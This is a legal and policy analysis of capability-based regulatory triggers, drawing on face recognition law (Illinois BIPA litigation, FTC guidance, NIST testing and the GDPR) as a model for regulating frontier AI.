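# Drawing regulatory lines by capability: what face recognition law shows for frontier AI

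## Capability as a legal trigger, and the steps of face processing

In AI regulation, a trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. A law that requires developers to test a model before release, or to report accidents with it, needs a way to identify the models it covers, since few people want to impose those duties on the maker of a spam filter. This is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Legislators worry about what these models can do, but abilities are hard to measure, so legislators have often settled for a proxy, which is something easier to measure that stands in for the thing they care about.

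Biometric law, which governs the use of bodily features to recognise people, has faced a similar choice for longer. Face software can find a face in a picture, guess the person's age, check a claimed identity or identify a stranger, and regulators have long thought that these abilities should be treated differently. A capability tier is a band of ability with its own set of duties, and a capability threshold is the point at which a system passes from one tier to the next. Nobody yet knows how well such tiers would work for frontier AI, and face recognition offers something like a trial run.

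### Five kinds of trigger

A legislator can hang a duty on any of five sorts of fact:

- The technology. The Illinois biometric statute of 2008, for instance, covers scans of face geometry.
- Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 of them.
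- Capability. A duty might begin once tests show that a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help.
- Use. A city might forbid its police to search camera footage for faces and leave the same software legal on a phone.
- The size of the company. A law might require a published safety plan only from developers whose yearly revenue exceeds a set sum.

Compute and revenue are practical triggers because a company can find both in its own records, but neither is what legislators fear. A capability trigger addresses that fear directly, but capability is hard to measure and the word "can" is ambiguous.

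The ambiguity is between latent capability, meaning what a system could do if someone configured or prompted it to, and exercised capability, meaning what its operator actually has it do. Mithal (2012) gave an example in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, testimony to the US Senate for the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Social networks at the time scanned newly uploaded photos and suggested names for the faces, but only the names of people the user already knew. The underlying technology could do more. In a 2011 study that Mithal cited, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University identified people in unnamed photos from a dating site by matching the photos to Facebook profile pictures. The study covered a small area, and Mithal did not think that companies could yet do the same on a wide scale. Still, a rule about exercised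 capability would have treated the tagging feature as a way to organise albums, while a rule about latent capability might have treated it as a way to identify strangers. Frontier models raise the same problem, because a model that its developer has trained to refuse requests for malicious code may still be able to write it.

### From photograph to template

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a template generator and a comparator. Detection means finding whether an image contains a face, and where. Some products need only this step, such as cameras that focus on faces and systems that count people in a queue. The next step is alignment, in which the software crops the face out, rotates it (usually by the position of the eyes) and shrinks it to a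 standard square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores.

A neural network then turns the square into a face template, a list of numbers used to compare faces. The network's first layer computes many weighted averages of the pixels, applies a non-linear function to the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same with different weights. The last layer's output is the template. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting the weights until templates of the same person are more alike than templates of different people. In 2014, researchers at Facebook showed that this method was effective, using 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. Once trained, such a network can make a template of a face that was not in the training set.

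The easy step is comparing two templates, x and y. The software treats them as points in a space of many dimensions and computes how close they are. One common measure is the angle between them, whose cosine is (x · y) / (|x| |y|). The result is a similarity score, not a probability. Each vendor uses its own scale, so a score of 0.8 from one product can't be compared directly with a 0.8 from another.

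Verification compares one face with one stored template to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one face with many stored templates, called a gallery, to find out who the person is. Most search systems repeat the one-to-one comparison for every template in the gallery and sort the scores. A sizeable minority use faster indexes that avoid going through the whole gallery.

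So one template-making network can serve both verification and identification. An identifier differs from a verifier mainly in having a gallery, with names or web links attached to its entries. Searching the gallery takes little compute. The National Academies cite an accurate algorithm that searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A law that placed verification and identification in separate tiers would therefore separate functions that may share the same software. Regulators could not use training compute to distinguish them, because the network and its training would be the same in both.

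Categorisation, which assigns a person to a group such as an age band or sex, is a separate process from recognition, although most tiered schemes place it between finding a face and naming it. A categorising program guesses the group directly from a single image, whereas recognition compares two images, and the National Academies describe the machinery as entirely different. The two still overlap in products. Templates can reveal a person's sex, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that systems built to verify identity may also estimate age, gender or emotional state.

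### The threshold, and the size of the search

No two photographs of a face produce quite the same template, so the system needs a similarity threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. The system's owner sets it, often on the vendor's advice. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones.

Suppose the owner picks a threshold at which the system mistakes two different people for the same person once in a million comparisons. This rate is realistic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000, and Grother's slides on those tests report how often an algorithm rejects the right person at this false match rate. With one-to-one verification, a stranger who tries to unlock a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in.

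If the owner searches 10 million templates with a photograph of somebody who is in no database, the expected number of false matches is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or ten. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the search correctly returns nobody is about e^−10, or one in 22,000. To reduce wrongful results to one search in a hundred, the owner would need a false match rate of one in a billion, a thousand times stricter than one in a million.

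Real systems depart from this arithmetic in several ways. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) accounts for differences between demographic groups by multiplying each group's false match rate by the number of its members in the gallery, then adding the products. The sum approximates the share of searches that wrongly return somebody, provided that the rates are very small relative to the size of the gallery, though NIST points to an algorithm that does not follow the rule. Romine reported in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, testimony to Congress in 2020, that false positive rates in one-to-one tests often varied across groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. If the rate for one person's face were ten times the average, the search above would produce a hundred false matches for that person instead of ten.

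Large searches can still be useful. The highest score for a wrong match rises only slowly as the gallery grows, much as the tallest person among 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest among 1,000. A modest increase in the threshold can therefore prevent many of the added false matches, though not those between identical twins. When the person is in the gallery and the photos are good, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches among 12 million people. Problems arise mainly in searches for people who are not in the gallery, and the National Academies found that algorithms could not yet report an absence without losing some of their ability to find true matches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)? (2025)* offers a way to estimate from the search results whether the person is absent from the gallery, though the method seems to work only with newer matchers.

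The risk of error in a search also depends on settings outside the network. Users of a search system can generally adjust the threshold and the number of candidates it returns, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025). American police usually search with no threshold, so the system always lists the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A human reviewer then has to reject the wrong ones. By 2024 there were six known wrongful arrests after such searches, all of Black people.

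At the other extreme, some searches are so small that they behave like verification. US airports check travellers at the gate by one-to-many matching, and the gallery may hold only the passengers on the flight. With 300 passengers and the one-in-a-million setting, the expected number of false matches per search is 0.0003. The check is technically identification, but its purpose is to confirm that a traveller is entitled to board, and its error rate is far closer to that of the phone lock than to that of the police search. A legal line between one-to-one and one-to-many matching groups the gate check with the police search, and its risks do not explain that grouping.

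### Duties attached to the higher tiers

In the July 2012 testimony, Mithal described a spectrum from detecting a face to naming an unknown one, and said that in many cases the risk to privacy grew with the sophistication of the technology. In October, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff turned this into advice for companies in a report called "Facing Facts". A shop whose digital sign estimated the age and sex of passers-by should give them clear notice before they came near it. A social network that recognised faces should let users turn the feature off and have their biometric data deleted. The strictest recommendation was that a company should get a person's affirmative consent before revealing their identity to someone who could not otherwise have known it. That condition depends on who receives the name as well as on what the technology can do.

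The staff also asked companies to get consent before using face images in a way they had not disclosed when collecting them. This trigger is based on use and applies in any tier. All of this was guidance and created no new law, but Rosch (2012), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, still thought it went "too far, too soon".

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, published the clearest set of tiers in *Understanding Facial Detection, Characterization and Recognition Technologies* (2018). The single sheet lists five, each with its own form of notice and consent.

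| Tier | Example | Notice and consent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Camera autofocus | None |
| Categorisation ("characterization") | A shop sign that picks advertisements by sex | Notice |
| Unique persistent identifier | Following one shopper's movements through a store | Notice and a chance to opt out, with other safeguards |
| Verification | Entry to a secure building | Notice and express consent at enrolment |
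| Identification | Suggested names for faces in photos | Notice and express consent at enrolment, with exceptions such as physical security |

On this ladder, verification and identification carry the same basic duty, so the heaviest obligation begins once a template is linked to a known person, before anyone searches a crowd. The middle tier holds systems that recognise a returning face without knowing whose it is, and a law about "identifying" people is hard to interpret for these systems.

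NIST uses its categories to organise tests and leaves it to others to impose duties. Romine distinguished detection, analysis (NIST's word for categorisation) and recognition, with verification and identification as the two forms of recognition. In 2023 NIST split its testing programme into recognition and analysis. Grother describes recognition as concerning who is in an image and analysis as concerning what is in it.

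The National Academies' committee kept the terms for the steps of face processing but largely stopped using the steps to decide which rules apply. It left categorisation out of its study, and for recognition it tied safeguards to particular uses. For example, an employer may make enrolment compulsory for access to a workplace, while an airline should tell passengers that they can opt out. Police at a protest should identify only people they suspect of a crime. A shop should check a customer's identity document before throwing them out as a known shoplifter. The National Academies report that all the members wanted some uses permitted, some restricted and some probably banned, but that they could not agree on which.

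The reason for looking past technical performance was that better software reduces only the harms that come from error, such as wrongful arrests after a false match. Other harms, as the National Academies observe, become more salient as the technology grows more accurate and capable. A better matcher can make it easier to identify a dissident in a crowd, for example. A regulator writing capability into law has to say which kind of harm the tier is meant to address, because a minimum accuracy standard deals only with harms from error.

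The meaning of "facial recognition" is still unsettled in law. The Congressional Research Service compares two recent bills in Congress. One would define the term to include systems that infer emotion from a face, and the other would limit it to systems that identify people or verify who they are. Only the first bill would regulate a system that just infers emotion.

The cases that follow test whether legal rules based on what a system can do still work when the same software can perform several functions, or whether courts and legislators end up asking how the operator uses it. Frontier AI raises a further question because a general-purpose model has no short list of functions like the one for face processing, so someone would first have to define its capability tiers.

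## Illinois: does a face scan count if it cannot name anyone?

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) was the first American statute on how companies collect biometric data, and it is the basis for most of the large US lawsuits over face recognition. The act defines what it covers by technology, listing types of scan. But since 2017, judges have increasingly read the list as covering only scans that could identify somebody, which is a test of capability. They have had to decide how to apply this test, often using evidence from the company that wrote the software.

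### The statute and its price

The legislature had payments in mind. Companies had been testing finger scans in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias around Chicago, and one of them, Pay By Touch, had gone bankrupt with its customers' fingerprints on file. Unlike account numbers, fingerprints can't be replaced if they are stolen. In the Act's opening findings, the Illinois General Assembly (2008) said that most of the public was "weary" (presumably meaning "wary") of biometrics tied to finances and that nobody yet fully knew the ramifications of the technology.

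Section 10 (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*) defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour, so it probably doesn't cover software that follows people by their clothing and build. It separately defines "biometric information" as information in any format that is based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". The definition of an identifier has no condition about identifying people, and much of the Illinois litigation comes from that omission. European data protection law includes such a condition in its main definition.

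Before a private company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. A company that holds identifiers must publish a schedule for destroying them, at the latest three years after the person's last dealings with it. BIPA has a single threshold, and these duties apply to any scan above it, whether the scan verifies one employee at a door lock or searches for strangers in a crowd.

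Unlike most American privacy statutes, BIPA lets individuals sue. A court may award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is larger, plus legal fees. In 2019, in a case about an amusement park that took a boy's thumbprint for his season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not show any loss. In 2023 it held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan is a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint four times a day, 250 days a year, would have 1,000 claims a year, worth between $1 million and $5 million. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

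The legislature responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied that limit to lawsuits already pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Total damages can still be large when a class includes millions of people, so defendants have good reason to argue that what they made was never an identifier.

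### Templates made from photographs

Face software usually works from a photograph rather than a live face. BIPA excludes photographs, so an early dispute was whether the Act covers a template made from one. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), Google Photos had made templates of the faces in photographs uploaded from phones and grouped similar faces together. One plaintiff, Lindabeth Rivera, had no Google Photos account; somebody else had photographed her. Google argued that the exclusion also covers anything a company derives from a photograph, and that a scan of face geometry requires the person to be present.

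Judge Edmond Chang, of the federal trial court in Chicago, refused to dismiss the case. On his reading an identifier is a set of measurements of the body, and it makes no difference whether a company takes them from a face or from a picture of one. To explain what the listed items had in common, he described them as measurements "that can be used to identify a person". The phrase did the plaintiffs no harm at the time, since grouping pictures of the same person was what Google's templates were for. Defendants found a use for it later. (Rivera's suit failed in 2018 on a different ground, when the judge found that she had suffered no concrete injury that a federal court could hear.)

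*Patel v. Facebook* (2019) concerned Tag Suggestions, a photo-tagging feature that computed what Facebook called a face signature for each face and compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends. The plaintiffs were Illinois users whose templates Facebook had stored, so there was little doubt that the system could name them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, and let the case go ahead as a class action.

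The judges in *Patel* reasoned largely from what a face template could be used to do. They observed that once Facebook had a person's template, it could find that person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day. It also seemed likely to them that somebody could use the template to recognise the person in a surveillance picture from the street. The ruling was about the right to sue and the form of the lawsuit, so the court did not have to decide what counts as an identifier. Facebook settled the case for $650 million.

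### Passport photos, lipstick and image hashes

Google and Facebook had both built systems to link pictures of the same person. Later suits concerned software that measured faces for other purposes, and in those cases federal judges in Chicago began to ask whether the defendant could tell whose face it was.

In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy*, customers sued over software that scanned their faces at a drugstore to check that their passport photos met the government's rules. In December 2022 the court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that they gave CVS anything, such as a name or an address, that would let it connect the scan with a person. They amended their complaint to add that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the store before the scan, and in May 2023 the court allowed the case to continue. The scanning software was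 the same in both complaints, but the second alleged that CVS also had the information it needed to identify the people scanned.

*Castelaz v. Estée Lauder* (2024) concerned a virtual try-on tool that measured a shopper's lips and eyes in a camera image closely enough to add make-up to them. The court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had alleged no facts showing that Estée Lauder could identify them, either from the scan alone or by combining it with other information.

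The software in *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024) did even less with faces. Twitter, now X, ran uploaded pictures through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that reduces a picture to a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of known abusive images. The plaintiff had uploaded a photo that showed his face. Such a hash helps software recognise other copies of the same picture, but not different pictures of the same man. The judge dismissed the suit, finding nothing in the complaint to suggest that PhotoDNA measured face geometry or that the hash could identify anyone.

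*Martell* would have come out the same way on a plain reading of the list, because a hash of a whole image is not a scan of a face. The capability test probably did change the result in *Castelaz*, where the try-on tool scanned the geometry of a face. The plaintiffs lost because of that test, which the definition of an identifier does not expressly contain. An appeals court endorsed the test in June 2024, four days after *Martell*.

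### Zellmer and the template without a match

Clayton Zellmer, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature computed a face signature from each photo and compared it with the stored templates of people who had enabled face recognition and were connected to the uploader. The feature deleted each signature whether or not it found a match, so the signatures existed for only a fraction of a second. Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had none for Zellmer.

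The trial judge had ruled for Facebook because the company could not practically get consent from every stranger who appeared in a user's photos. The appeals court disagreed because BIPA protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer". A company that holds a stranger's identifier therefore needs the stranger's consent, even when it is hard to get. Meta still won, because the court did not consider a face signature an identifier.

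The court reasoned that an "identifier" is ordinarily something that identifies, and that a statutory definition can narrow a word without discarding its ordinary meaning. An item must therefore be on BIPA's list and also be able to identify a person. The court compared a case in which the US Supreme Court refused to treat a woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on a rival's door knob as a user of chemical weapons, although the statutory definition seemed to cover her. Everything on BIPA's list is unique to a person, which suggested a common theme, and other parts of the Act, including the definition of biometric information, depend on identification. The court also relied on *Rivera* and on *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc* (2020), in which a judge in the Southern District of Illinois had rejected Apple's defence that it did not use face scans to identify people. The judge thought it was enough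 that such data could identify someone.

The test is what the data can do, and a company's good behaviour is no defence. The remaining question of fact was whether a face signature could identify Zellmer. Meta offered a declaration by Gary McCoy, a product manager, who described the signature as an abstract representation of a cropped image. He said that it revealed no distances between features and that nobody could reverse-engineer it, and concluded that non-users were anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer pointed out that the signature could predict a person's age and sex, that Facebook had switched on a "recognizable indicator" for it, and that the data included coordinates of the face within the photo. The court answered that knowing someone's sex rules out only half the population (and Facebook's software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman). It added that the indicator meant only that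 the picture contained a usable face, and that the coordinates did not show whose face it was. Finding no real dispute, the court ruled for Meta without a trial.

The court was right about sex and age, but the rest of its reasoning is harder to reconcile with how templates work. Software recognises a face by comparing one template with another, so nobody needs to reverse-engineer a template, and Facebook computed signatures in order to match them. If Zellmer had been a user with a template on file, the same kind of string would ordinarily have brought up his name, as it did for the plaintiffs in *Patel*, but Facebook had no entry for him in its gallery. McCoy's statement that it was impossible to identify non-users was true of the system as Facebook ran it, but it does not show that the numbers themselves could not identify anybody. If the company had kept the signatures and attached names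 from photo captions, it could presumably have built an entry for him too.

The court announced a test of latent capability but applied it to the system as Facebook had configured it. This approach has some merit. Facebook deleted the signatures at once and kept no template of Zellmer, so he ran much less risk than a user did, and a rule that ignored the gallery of stored templates would treat the two alike. But the court left open whether making a signature and deleting it a moment later counts as "collecting" it. By ruling that it does not, the court could have reached the same result without deciding whether a face signature can identify someone.

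The *Zellmer* judges also had to rely on what the parties told them. In *Patel*, their own court had described the same feature as extracting the distances between the eyes, nose and ears, but in *Zellmer* it accepted that a face signature reveals no such measurements. The later description is probably more accurate for a neural network's output. However, it came from the defendant, and the plaintiff offered no evidence strong enough to contradict it. The judges repeatedly limited their conclusion to "the record before us", so another plaintiff with an expert witness might do better in a case about the same software.

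### The case for the list as written

Not every judge accepted that a face scan must be able to identify someone to count as an identifier. The main opinion on the other side is *Colombo v. YouTube* (2023), which concerned two YouTube tools. One let uploaders blur faces in videos. According to the complaint, its software scanned a video and sorted out the different faces so that the uploader could choose among them. The other tool picked out expressive faces for the thumbnail images that advertise a video. Judge James Donato of the federal trial court in San Francisco, who was also the trial judge in *Zellmer*, refused to dismiss the case. He did not require the plaintiff to show that YouTube could put a name to any of the faces.

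His argument was textual. When a legislature defines a term, judges should apply that definition rather than a dictionary's. Illinois defined "biometric identifier" by a list that includes a scan of face geometry. Under the next definition, biometric information must be "used to identify an individual", so the legislature knew how to require identification. Its omission of that requirement for identifiers should therefore be treated as deliberate.

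The Ninth Circuit's reading can explain the difference in wording, though. An identifier must be *able* to identify someone, while biometric information counts only if somebody *uses* it to do so, and neither condition makes the other redundant. This reading also avoids an odd consequence of *Colombo*, that a tool that hides people's identities needs written consent from everyone it hides.

The Ninth Circuit was less consistent about how much such consequences should matter. When it rejected the trial judge's practical argument in *Zellmer*, it cited the Illinois rule that judges must apply clear text even where the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". A few pages later, it defended its own reading partly on the ground that Meta would not have to abandon services or risk endless liability. If the text is clear enough to override practical objections, *Colombo* gives the simpler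 reading of it.

*Zellmer* binds the federal trial courts in California, so Judge Donato's reading no longer controls there. It carries less authority in Illinois. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, pointed out that nobody ordinarily regards the Ninth Circuit as the leading expert on an Illinois statute, and thought the question might reach the Illinois Supreme Court. In August 2026, in a case about Samsung phones, the Seventh Circuit assumed without deciding that face templates are identifiers.

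### Able to identify, with what?

Few pieces of data can identify a person on their own. Even a fingerprint has to be compared with another print. A test based on whether a company can identify someone therefore has to specify what else the company may use to do so. This issue has come up in a lawsuit about voices.

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger who had used their audio functions for tasks such as dictating messages, sued Meta for collecting her voiceprint without consent. Meta answered that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, of the same San Francisco court as Judge Donato, refused to rule for Meta without a trial, in an order unsealed in June 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes her central reason, which was that "BIPA applies if it could", whether or not Meta had actually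 identified Delgado. Delgado produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that match data probabilistically. The judge also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a speaker first supplies a sample under their own name.

Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that it remained in dispute whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice, and the judge declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint.

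Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to MLex's summary in *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), it wanted the appeals court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint merely because its holder has the technical means to convert it into a different kind of data, which could identify the speaker when combined with other data. The plaintiffs replied that the jury should decide the extent of Meta's capabilities (MLex, *Meta shouldn't get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints, plaintiffs say*, 2026). In July Judge Illston refused permission, holding that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026).

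Meta's objection has some force. A photograph relates to a face template roughly as a recording relates to a voiceprint. If being able to convert data were enough to make it an identifier, every photograph held by a company with face recognition software would be one, even though the Act expressly excludes photographs. However, the Act's exclusions do not mention voice recordings. *Zellmer* also concerned data that Meta had already converted into numbers, so it gives little guidance on data that a company could convert but hasn't.

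The two courts also measured ability differently. The *Zellmer* court looked at Facebook's existing comparison step and found no template for the plaintiff, while the judge in *Delgado* looked at the company's wider records and infrastructure. If the Ninth Circuit had done the same in 2024, it would have had to consider the other information Facebook held about the people in its users' photos, and Meta might well have had to face a jury.

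A test based on everything a company could do with its data also has no fixed boundary. The same recordings might count as biometric for a large technology company but not for a small dentist's office, until the office buys speaker recognition software. Lawyers for employers have therefore been cautious. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises businesses to check whether their meeting transcription tools attribute speech to particular speakers, and to get consent before collecting any voice data they could link to a person.

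### Templates on a phone

BIPA is also hard to apply when software can recognise people but its maker never sees the results. Phones now group photographs by face, which puts them on the middle rung of the Future of Privacy Forum's ladder, at least until the owner adds a name. BIPA's duties fall on a company that is "in possession of" an identifier or has collected, captured or otherwise obtained one. It is unclear whether a phone maker possesses the templates on a phone it has sold.

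Courts have disagreed about whether a company controls the biometric data its software collects on users' devices. In *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc* (2021), the Southern District of Illinois allowed a claim over the Photos app to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that only Apple, not users, could access the faceprints on users' devices or switch the feature off. An Illinois appellate court reached the opposite result in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), which concerned the fingerprint and face locks on iPhones. It held that the plaintiffs had confused the product with the company, since the user captured her own biometric data with tools Apple had sold her and could delete the data and disable the locks. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a Chicago judge similarly distinguished controlling face-scanning software from controlling the scans.

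The Seventh Circuit chose the second approach on August 7, 2026, in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw). The case concerned the Gallery app that Samsung installs on phones and tablets. According to the plaintiffs, the app scanned every saved picture for faces, measured the spacing and shape of their features, computed a template for each face and grouped the pictures that matched. Users could not turn this off. The trial court had dismissed the suit. Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* recounts that, in its first ruling, the trial court agreed with *Zellmer* that an identifier must be able to identify a specific person.

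The appeals court turned directly to whether Samsung controlled the face templates. The Illinois Supreme Court had said in *Cothron* that the Act's verbs "all mean to gain control", and possession ordinarily means control as well. Samsung had designed the app, but the plaintiffs had alleged nothing to suggest that it could access, alter or use the templates. They pointed out that users could once back up their photos to Samsung's servers, but the court replied that the templates were not necessarily backed up too. They also cited a privacy policy under which Samsung "may collect" biometrics, but the court said this did not show that Samsung had collected these templates.

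The judges imagined a company that sells a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to cast an image of the sitter onto paper. An artist who fills a portfolio with portraits has collected facial information, but the manufacturer has not. The comparison is a little strained, as the court partly admitted. A camera lucida requires someone to draw the face, whereas the Gallery app automatically made templates of every face, including those of friends and passers-by who had not agreed to it. The Act's purpose is a stronger ground for the ruling. The legislature was worried about companies building up stores of biometric data and losing them, and a template that never leaves its owner's phone adds little to any such store.

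The ruling gives companies a reason to keep templates on the device. It also means that a phone may be fully able to recognise faces while its maker has no duties under BIPA. The court did not need to measure what the software could do.

### Templates under lock

Seven weeks later a trial judge reached a different result for Apple, in the *Hazlitt* lawsuit under another plaintiff's name. The iPhone's Photos app sorts pictures into a People album using faceprints of 128 numbers each. Apple had argued in 2025 that the feature does not "know" the actual identity of anyone in the album, according to MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025). In August 2026, MLex reported, Apple added that it had never controlled the data because of end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's own devices hold the keys.

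Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's arguments on September 30, 2026. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account and quotes the order at length. Apple syncs faceprints to its own servers. The judge held that Apple can control them without being able to read them, because it can still lock, move or delete them. She ruled for Apple only on "face crops", the cut-out pictures of faces that the software makes along the way, and removed from the case the group of users whose claims rested on those alone.

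The plaintiffs did not win either, and the judge left three questions for trial: whether a faceprint counts as a scan of face geometry, whether it can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls faceprints that never leave the user's device. The answers may decide the case, because nobody disputes that Apple neither published a retention policy for the feature nor asked Illinois users for written consent. Before the September order, the plaintiffs had estimated that the class might include 6.5 million people. Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) multiplied that estimate by the statutory damages to get a range of $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion, even with the 2024 limit of one award per person.

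The Samsung and Apple rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Samsung won on the pleadings because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that any template left the phone. The Apple case had reached discovery, and the evidence showed templates on the company's servers. This procedural difference matters for any test that depends on how software works internally. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that technology companies know far more about their systems than consumers do, but it still required the plaintiffs to present a plausible case before they could demand internal documents. It suggested that they look at patents and other public disclosures.

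The Apple case also exposes an ambiguity in the phrase "capable of identifying". In *Castelaz* the test was whether the defendant could work out who the plaintiffs were. Apple would easily prevail on that test if it really cannot decrypt the faceprints on its servers. In the 2020 *Hazlitt* ruling the test was whether anyone could use data of this kind to identify a person. Encryption would not help Apple there, because the user's own phone can read the faceprints and match them. *Zellmer* cites the *Hazlitt* test with approval but then examines what Meta could do. If a jury has to decide whether a faceprint can identify someone, its answer will depend heavily on which test the judge gives it.

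A grouping feature also raises the question of what it means to identify someone. Photos can match one man's face across forty pictures, but any name comes from the phone's owner. Apple says this is not identification, but reliably picking one man out of a whole library is most of the technical task of identifying him, and the owner can type a name in a few seconds. CVS's customers got their case past a motion to dismiss on not much more than that.

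### Exemptions that ignore capability

Courts decide some BIPA cases without considering whether a face scan can identify anyone. The Act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and Chicago judges had used this exclusion to dismiss several suits over websites that let shoppers try on glasses virtually. On July 10, 2026, the Seventh Circuit revived such a suit against Gunnar Optiks, an eyewear retailer. AHLA's *Seventh Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Biometric Privacy Suit Against Eyewear Retailer* (2026) explains that the company had failed to show that the exclusion covered its facial scans. The try-on tool resembles the one in *Castelaz*, but the ruling was about the health care exclusion and does not settle whether such a tool can identify anyone.

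The Act also exempts many financial institutions. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit extended this exemption to a contractor that had supplied voice-ID technology to a financial firm (*Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, 2026, summarised by the state bar association, ISBA). Such a system is designed to recognise customers by voice, so it would presumably pass any test of ability to identify. But the contractor owed no duties under BIPA because it was serving a financial firm.

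Meta is now trying a bolder version of this defence. Facebook and Instagram users have accused the company of using their facial data to train AI models. In November 2026, Meta asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos and that the whole company is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary.

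## GDPR: when a face image becomes biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, applies its strictest rules to a face scan only if the data can identify someone and the operator is processing it for that purpose. The first condition is roughly the one American judges read into BIPA. BIPA's definition of an identifier has no equivalent of the second, which European regulators have used to reach different results from the American courts on very similar software.

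### Ability in Article 4, purpose in Article 9

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. A template that can find a stranger in a gallery allows identification, and one that unlocks a phone confirms it, so the definition covers both. (The EU's AI Act has its own definition, which leaves out the words about unique identification.)

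Article 9(1) prohibits processing several sensitive kinds of data, such as health data and data revealing ethnic origin. It covers biometric data only where the processing is "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A company covered by the prohibition needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), and for a shop or an advertiser the only realistic one is usually explicit consent. If the prohibition doesn't apply, the company must still tell people what it is doing and have a legal basis for it. That basis can be its own "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those people's interests but can rely on without their consent.

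Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, a photograph counts as biometric data only when somebody processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. Without this limit, a school might need an Article 9 exception for its class photo. The recital also settles the point that Google disputed in *Rivera*, since a face template computed from a picture in an album meets the definition even though the picture itself does not.

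The ability to identify people and the purpose of identifying them don't always occur together. A guard who compares a visitor's face with the photo on a staff pass wants to identify the visitor, but produces no biometric data because a human glance is not technical processing. A shop, by contrast, might estimate its customers' ages from templates made by a face recognition network. The templates could identify people, so they meet the definition in Article 4(14), but Article 9 probably doesn't apply because the shop only wants to know the customers' ages. If the shop later compares the templates with one another to spot regular customers, Article 9 does apply, even though the network hasn't changed.

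| System | Able to identify? | Purpose of identifying? | Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard checks a photo pass by eye | No technical processing | Yes | No |
| Screen classifies faces by age and sex without templates | No | No | No |
| Screen estimates age from recognition templates | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Screen recognises a returning visitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

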